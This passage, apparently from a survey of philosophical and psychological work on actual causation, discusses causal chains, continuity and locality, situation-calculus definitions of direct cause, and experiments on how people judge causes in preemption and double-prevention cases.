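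Aptness alone also doesn't determine which chains are enough for causation. Suppose the bodyguard spills antidote into the king's coffee. The assassin, who has to poison the king but doesn't want to kill him, adds poison only because she has seen the bodyguard do this. The story has the same equations as early preemption. Evident Mediation requires a variable for whether the poison is neutralised, which changes the equations, but a difference chain still links the antidote to the king's survival. McDonald thinks it may be right to call the antidote a cause, but many philosophers disagree.

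A model may also be accurate only relative to a range of possibilities. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald starts from three widely accepted rules: the values of a variable must exclude one another, they must cover all the alternatives, and different variables must stand for distinct things. Suppose two lamps share a switch, and a single piece of wire can complete only one lamp's circuit at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so they belong in one variable, but if we allow for a second piece of wire, they need separate variables. As we have seen, under some definitions, whether a switch counts as a cause depends on this choice.

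McDonald concludes that actual causation is relative to a range of possibilities. For example, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things lives beside a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. A chip's being red caused her to peck if the chip could only have been scarlet or cyan, but not if it could have been another shade of red. The same idea would explain why the verdict on the sergeant's order depended on what the major could have ordered. Someone who requires a chain can accept this relativity, as long as they use the same possibilities to look for the chain and to judge the causal claim.

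### No next moment

If time is dense, we can keep refining a model forever. Between any two moments s and t there is another, (s + t)/2, so no two moments are adjacent, and no earlier cause comes immediately before its effect. Bertrand Russell raised this problem in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913). If there is a gap between cause and effect, something could happen in it to prevent the effect. If the cause instead lasts right up to the effect, only its last part seems to matter. But that part has an earlier part, which seems not to matter either, and so on without end.

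Spohn avoids the problem by restricting his theory to discrete time. He hopes to extend his results to continuous time later, as mathematicians did with the theory of random processes. His models still contain chains of direct causes, but only relative to the chosen variables. He sees only one way to remove this relativity, which is to use a model that contains every variable there is, and he is unsure that this makes sense.

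If such a model had a variable for every moment, most of the direct causes would no longer be direct. Holding the rock's flight fixed hides the influence of Suzy's throw, and holding the rest of the flight fixed likewise hides the influence of each stage. The only earlier causes that would still be direct are those that act across a gap, like Merlin's spell, and these are the causes that Locality rules out.

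Infinite models also undermine the proof that every but-for cause has a sufficiency chain, which works back from the effect one arrow at a time. Suppose that Suzy throws at time 0 and her rock arrives one second later. Let R(t) be 1 if the rock is on course at time t, and include only the times 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on:

R(1) = R(½)

R(½) = R(¼)

R(¼) = R(⅛), and so on

We never reach the throw, however far back we trace the rock's course from R(1). The equations hold if every R is 1 and also if every R is 0, whether or not Suzy throws. No single link connects the throw to the flight, so we would have to add a condition on the whole series, such as that R(t) approaches the value of the throw as t approaches 0.

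Peter Menzies kept the chain but gave up the idea that its links are direct. His 1989 theory, which Peressini (2017) describes in *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind*, builds on Lewis's account of chance. For any finite set of times between the cause and the effect, the theory requires events at those times, each of which would have been much less probable without the one before. We can always divide a link further by choosing more times, and the requirement applies however short the gap between them is.

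Lewis required only one chain, but this condition requires one for every choice of times. In early preemption, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock only once Billy can no longer step in, so the last link fails if we choose only earlier times. To count her throw as a cause, we would have to apply the condition separately to the periods before and after some later moment, and then join the two processes.

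Peressini takes Menzies's condition to amount to requiring that the probability of the effect never decreases from the time of the cause to the time of the effect. This requirement seems too strong. A gust of wind may push a rolling golf ball slightly off line and make it less likely to drop into the hole. If the ball drops in anyway, each stage of its path may still have depended on the one before.

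In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Physics* (2002), Marc Lange defines locality without referring to chains. His condition is roughly that for any event, any distance δ > 0 and any length of time τ > 0, the event has a complete set of causes that all lie within δ and τ of it. Newton's law of gravity, read literally, violates this condition because the Sun affects the Earth from 150 million kilometres away.

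This definition needs no direct causes, but it doesn't guarantee a chain either. We could trace an effect to a cause half a second earlier, then to a cause of that a quarter of a second earlier, then an eighth, and so on, without ever getting back a full second. The definition can also be satisfied when one cause acts at a distance, if the effect has enough other causes nearby. Suppose a spreading fire reaches a building just as a distant spell sets it alight. The fire and the oxygen around it may satisfy Lange's definition, even though nothing connects the spell to the burning. Lange's locality therefore requires every effect to have enough causes close to it, but doesn't require every cause to be connected to its effect, as Hall's does.

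### Causes in a sequence of actions

Some computer scientists define direct causes by their place in a sequence of actions. They use the situation calculus, a logical language that describes a history as a series of actions, one at a time. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, build on a definition from 2021 by Khan and Lespérance. An action is the direct cause of an effect if

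1. the effect did not hold just before the action, and
2. it held just after the action and at every later step of the history.

So the direct cause is the action that made the effect true for good. To find indirect causes, we ask which earlier action made it true for good that the direct cause could happen and would have this result. We then repeat the question for that action, working back through the history.

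In one example, a robot sends a message and then moves through two risky locations to a safe one. It becomes vulnerable to attack when it enters the second risky location, and it remains vulnerable afterwards. That move is the direct cause of its vulnerability. The move into the first risky location is an indirect cause, because the robot had to be there to enter the second. The message and the final move are not causes.

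Khan and colleagues also consider the case where we know the robot's actions but not when it became vulnerable. The first risky move was *certainly* a cause, since it either made the robot vulnerable or enabled the move that did. The second was only *possibly* a cause, because the robot might already have been vulnerable.

This method handles late preemption easily. Suzy's hit makes it permanently true that the bottle is broken, and her throw made the hit possible, while Billy's throw did neither. But the definition treats a chain of enabling actions as enough for causation, which is a problem in an example from *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026). A reactor's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the system's being down. Under the definition, the repair is also a cause,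 because a system that is already down can't fail, and so is the first failure, because nobody can repair a system that is working. Yet the second failure would have left the system down even without the first failure and the repair.

The 2021 definition also assumes that effects begin when an action happens, which isn't true of continuous change. In the 2026 paper's reactor, the core heats up by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has burst, 55 if the cooling has failed, and 100 if both have happened. Suppose the core starts at −50 degrees, a pipe bursts immediately, and the cooling fails two seconds later. The temperature passes 1,000 degrees after 11.8 seconds, when no action happens. The cooling failure also doesn't pass the but-for test for this effect if we wait long enough, because the burst pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees after 30 seconds.

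Khan, Mehmood and Zilles give two definitions of a direct cause for such cases and prove them equivalent. One is stated in terms of the contributions that actions make, which we can check with a modified but-for test. We remove the cause together with certain other actions, in particular any that it preempted, and see whether the effect still follows. The temperature can pass a limit well after the last action, so a cause can be direct in this sense even though infinitely many states of the reactor lie between it and its effect.

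## What people judge

Philosophers often say what most people would judge about a case without asking them. Hall asked people only informally about the two pilots, and Zhou decided alone which verdicts were intuitive. Other researchers have asked larger groups such questions.

Some of these experiments make participants pick *the* cause of an effect, while others ask whether a given event caused it, so participants can say yes to more than one. A continuity requirement concerns whether an event is a cause at all, so choices of a main cause bear on it only indirectly. Someone who picks Suzy's throw as the cause of the shattering may still think that her rock's hitting the bottle was also a cause.

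### Choosing one cause from a sequence

In *Temporal Continuity and the Judgment of Actual Causation*, Fermo and Kemp (2021) asked participants to imagine that they worked in a nuclear control room, monitoring networks of particle detectors on a screen. A detector turned from white to black when it became active, and each detector in a row activated the next a tenth of a second later. Every network ended in a detector called the Gauge of Critical Moment (GCM). Some networks had a single row leading to the gauge, while others had two branches, and the gauge came on only when the last detector of each branch was active. After every sequence, participants read the question "In this sequence what caused the activation of the GCM?" and had to click on exactly one detector.

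Fermo and Kemp's theory is that people trace changes back through time without a gap. In the continuous branch, each detector comes on just after the one before it, and the gauge comes on just after the last. People can therefore trace the changes from the gauge back to the detector that started this branch, and the theory predicts that they will pick that detector. The other branch, the waiting branch, finishes earlier. Its last detector stays black while the gauge waits for its second input, but staying black is not a change, so the tracing never enters this branch.

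In the first experiment, 30 participants each saw three single rows and 12 networks with two branches. The waiting branch either was active from the start or finished two, four or six seconds before the continuous branch began. Participants strongly preferred the detector that started a branch to the one next to the gauge. The estimate was 11.0 in log-odds (95% credible interval 2.6 to 28.7), where 0 means no preference. This analysis left out answers that named a detector in between. The preference for the continuous branch was weaker, at 1.7, and its interval (−0.06 to 3.7) just includes 0.

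A rival theory by the psychologist Barbara Spellman, that people pick the event that most raised the probability of the effect, predicts the same choices. Suppose each branch has a probability b of becoming active. The probability that the gauge will come on is b² at first, b once one branch has started, and 1 once both have. The first branch to start therefore raises the probability by b − b², or b(1 − b), and the second raises it by 1 − b, which is more unless b = 1. In this experiment the continuous branch always started second.

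The second experiment, with 100 participants, distinguished between the theories. Each participant saw one single row and six two-branch sequences, including some in which the continuous branch started first and finished last. In those sequences, Spellman's theory predicts a preference for the waiting branch, but participants still preferred the continuous one (estimate 1.9, interval 1.3 to 2.5), with odds of about seven to one. They still preferred the detectors that started a branch to those next to the gauge (estimate 5.0, interval 2.0 to 8.9).

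So people seem to follow unbroken sequences when they have to name one cause, but this doesn't show that they require one. The gauge needs both branches, so switching off the last detector of either would have kept it off, and both starting detectors have difference chains to the gauge. Fermo and Kemp think that both also have a physical connection to it, since we can picture the waiting detector as sending a signal the whole time. They allow that participants may have thought the two equally good causes and broken the tie for a superficial reason. Timing could also explain the choice, since the branches differ in what Lewis called influence. If the continuous branch had started slightly later, the gauge would have come on slightly later, but a small delay in the waiting branch would have changed nothing.

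### Whether the steps in between are causes

Livengood and Sytsma (2018), in *Actual Causation and Compositionality*, more directly test the claim that if one event causes another through intermediate events, each of those is an effect of the first event and a cause of the last. Lee and Bareinboim require something similar of intermediate events. Livengood and Sytsma find the claim plausible, but the judgments of the people they surveyed did not always fit it.

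In one story, Amy poisons her daughter Jessica's cup before going away. An unsuspecting babysitter, Courtney, gives Jessica juice in the cup, and Jessica dies. Participants rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), so they could call both women causes. The mean rating was 7.00 for "Amy caused Jessica's death" and 2.06 for "Courtney caused Jessica's death."

In *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, Bauer and Kornmesser (2023) suspected that participants had understood "caused" as "was responsible for". They ran 16 studies in Germany with 1,189 participants, after excluding another 1,370 who failed questions about the stories. They repeated the babysitter story and two others. In one, a man shoots his father, and the intermediate steps include the gun's hammer being released and the gunpowder exploding. In the other, a burst pipe wets a socket, a safety device breaks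 the circuit, and a lamp goes out, which ruins an experiment on plants. The table gives the mean ratings for the intermediate steps under different wordings.

| Statement | Babysitter | Hammer | Gunpowder | Safety device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 4.12 |
| The event caused the final outcome | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.59 | 4.23 |
| Without the event, no final outcome | 5.95 | 6.12 | 5.72 | 3.36 |
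| The event caused the next step | 5.12 | 5.83 | 5.06 | 6.25 |
| Without the event, no next step | 6.17 | 6.52 | 6.12 | 6.19 |

When the statement about the babysitter's action left out her name, the rating rose from 3.45 to 4.64. The difference between 4.64 and the neutral value of 4 was a small effect (r = 0.27). The but-for wording produced a large effect (r = 0.72). Bauer and Kornmesser conclude that the studies strongly support the claim that intermediate events are causes.

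That conclusion is too strong. The claim is about causes of the *final* outcome, and only the first two rows cover those. Participants can also agree that the father would have lived if the hammer had not been released without agreeing that its release caused his death. When the statements named events and kept the word "caused", the ratings for the hammer and gunpowder did not differ significantly from neutral. However, Bauer and Kornmesser cite an earlier study of the shooting in which participants rated a more detailed chain and agreed much more, even about the death itself.

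The studies better support a link-by-link requirement. When participants rated each step as a cause of the next, all the means were above the neutral point of 4. The lowest was 4.28, for "Nele's action of ingesting poison caused her death" (Nele is the child in the German version). This is not significantly above neutral, even though the poison clearly killed her. Participants were presumably reluctant to blame the child, which is good evidence that responsibility affects how people use the word "cause".

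Participants gave the safety device a low but-for rating for the final outcome. Bauer and Kornmesser suggest that this is a case of preemption, since a short circuit would have put the lamp out anyway. If so, participants should also have denied that the lamp would have stayed on without the device, but they rated that statement 6.19.

### Double prevention and omissions

In some cases of double prevention, as when Billy shoots down Enemy, no continuous process links an event to the effect that depends on it, so anyone who thinks causes need such a process should deny that the event is a cause. Henne and O'Neill (2022), in *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals*, describe a story in which Mike accidentally knocks a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter bumps into him, and the beer spills. People tend to say that Mike's knock caused the spill and that Peter's bump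 did not, although the beer would not have spilled without both. Henne and O'Neill confirmed this difference in four main experiments and three supplementary ones.

Tania Lombrozo had reported the same tendency in 2010 and defended Hall's view that people have more than one concept of causation. Her account predicts that people will not usually count a double preventer as a cause if the person acted unintentionally. In 2024, Thanawala and Erb challenged this account by varying the order of events. In their story, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package arrives. Participants favoured Clara over Anna as the cause when Clara acted last, but favoured Anna when Anna or Brad acted after Clara.

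No process runs from Clara to the package in any of these orders, so the lack of one cannot explain the reversal. Skow's distinction does not explain it either. Before the package reaches the scanner, nothing is holding it back, and Clara only removes a threat.

In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne explain the results without a second concept of causation. On their model, people imagine many ways things could have gone and judge how closely the effect correlates with each candidate cause. Suppose that Anna, Brad and Clara each act in half of the imagined situations, independently of one another. Anna's sending the package then makes a difference in three quarters of the situations, all except those in which the scanner is on and nobody unplugs it. Clara's unplugging the scanner makes a difference in only a quarter,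 those in which Anna has sent the package and Brad has turned on the scanner. On this model, Anna is therefore more of a cause than Clara, although the actual outcome depended on both.

The model accounts for the effect of order by assuming that people imagine changes to recent events more readily than to earlier ones. In the version that best fitted Thanawala and Erb's data, the probability of simply keeping an event as it was fell from 0.92 for the first event to 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at r = 0.88. But there were only eight averages, and the model has six adjustable parameters for the events, so comparison with simpler models is more informative. A model in which people just favour recent events reached r = 0.81 and wrongly predicted that participants would favour Clara when Brad acted last.

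Many of these studies compare how *much* two events count as causes. For instance, *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* describes most people as thinking that Mike caused the spill "to a greater degree" than Peter. Peter's bump can still be a cause if it gets a lower rating. The judgments would support a connection requirement only if people denied that his bump was a cause at all.

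People also describe causes with different verbs. In *Productive causation and compositionality*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas imagine that Billy could easily catch Suzy's rock but decides not to. It sounds natural to say that her throw *caused* the bottle to break and that his inaction *allowed* it to. They cite several studies that find such a contrast, including Walsh and Sloman (2011). But "allowed" isn't the natural verb for every double preventer. *Causal reasoning with forces* points out that someone who knocks out a post seems to cause the roof to collapse, whereas someone who pulls a plug seems to allow the water to drain. Both people remove something that was already holding the effect back.

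Quillien, Bramley and Lucas tested whether the contrast remains when two causes have equally direct connections. They showed 100 people a machine in which wires led from two nodes, G and P, to a third. The third node was on, and changing the state of either G or P would have turned it off. Participants had also seen the machine with only G or only P attached. G could turn the third node on by itself, but with only P attached it stayed off. Participants then chose, for both G and P, whether the node's state caused, allowed, prevented or made no difference to the third node being on.

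The researchers excluded 15 people who had not learned how the machine worked. Among the rest, "caused" was the most common answer for G. For P it was "made no difference", just ahead of "allowed". The odds of choosing "caused" were about 11 times as high for G as for P. The presence of a chain in the model cannot explain this contrast, because G and P each have a one-link difference chain to the third node. A missing wire cannot explain it either, although participants may have supposed that P's wire was carrying no signal.

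The researchers think people judge this way because they imagine disconnecting things. If we removed P, the third node would stay on, but if we removed G, it would go off. Similarly, if Jack had never been near the bottle, the beer would have spilled even without Peter's bump. In another experiment, with 69 participants after exclusions, the researchers changed only what a node did when nothing was attached to it. People were more likely to say that a second node caused the first node's state if the first node had a different state when alone. Gallow uses defaults to draw a similar distinction, but in this experiment the researchers could set the default themselves.

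### Judgments as a test of a theory

Many philosophers hold that a theory of causation should agree with what ordinary people say about particular cases. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, call this the folk attribution desideratum. They apply it to a computer that crashes whenever two people are logged in. Lauren and Jane both log in, but company policy permits only Lauren to. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts both logins as causes, because the two play the same role in the equation for the crash. Livengood and colleagues found that ordinary judgments do not match this result.

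The policy had no effect on how the computer crashed. If it affects people's answers, either their concept of causation includes responsibility, as Livengood and Sytsma believe, or they sometimes use the word "cause" to assign blame, as Bauer and Kornmesser believe. On both views, we can learn from a survey how people think and talk about causes, but people's refusal to call the babysitter a cause is poor evidence that nothing she did led to the death.

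Surveys are even weaker evidence about Locality. If everyone insisted that causes need a continuous process, this might show that the requirement is part of our concept, but it would not show that nothing in nature acts across a gap. Likewise, people's willingness to treat the Sun as acting directly on the Earth did not show that it did. *Folk intuitions of actual causation* (Rose 2016) goes further and presents experiments meant to show where ordinary judgments about causes go wrong.

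Those who test theories against intuitions can reply that they have little else to go on. A causal model contains variables, equations and values, none of which is labelled as a cause. The trainee assassin and railway switch cases have the same equations, so only our judgments make us want to treat them differently. Without the judgment that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, there would be no objection to the but-for test. L. A. Paul and Hall, whom Livengood and colleagues quote, are more cautious. They regard intuitions as important guides but think conflicts between them call for further analysis.

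This is a good reply on behalf of theories about what we mean by "cause". But anyone who relies on it must also accept common judgments they don't like. If the common judgment about Suzy counts against the but-for test, then the common judgment about Peter counts against treating his bump as a cause just because the spill depended on it. A philosopher who accepts only the first judgment needs a reason to trust people about Suzy but not about Peter.
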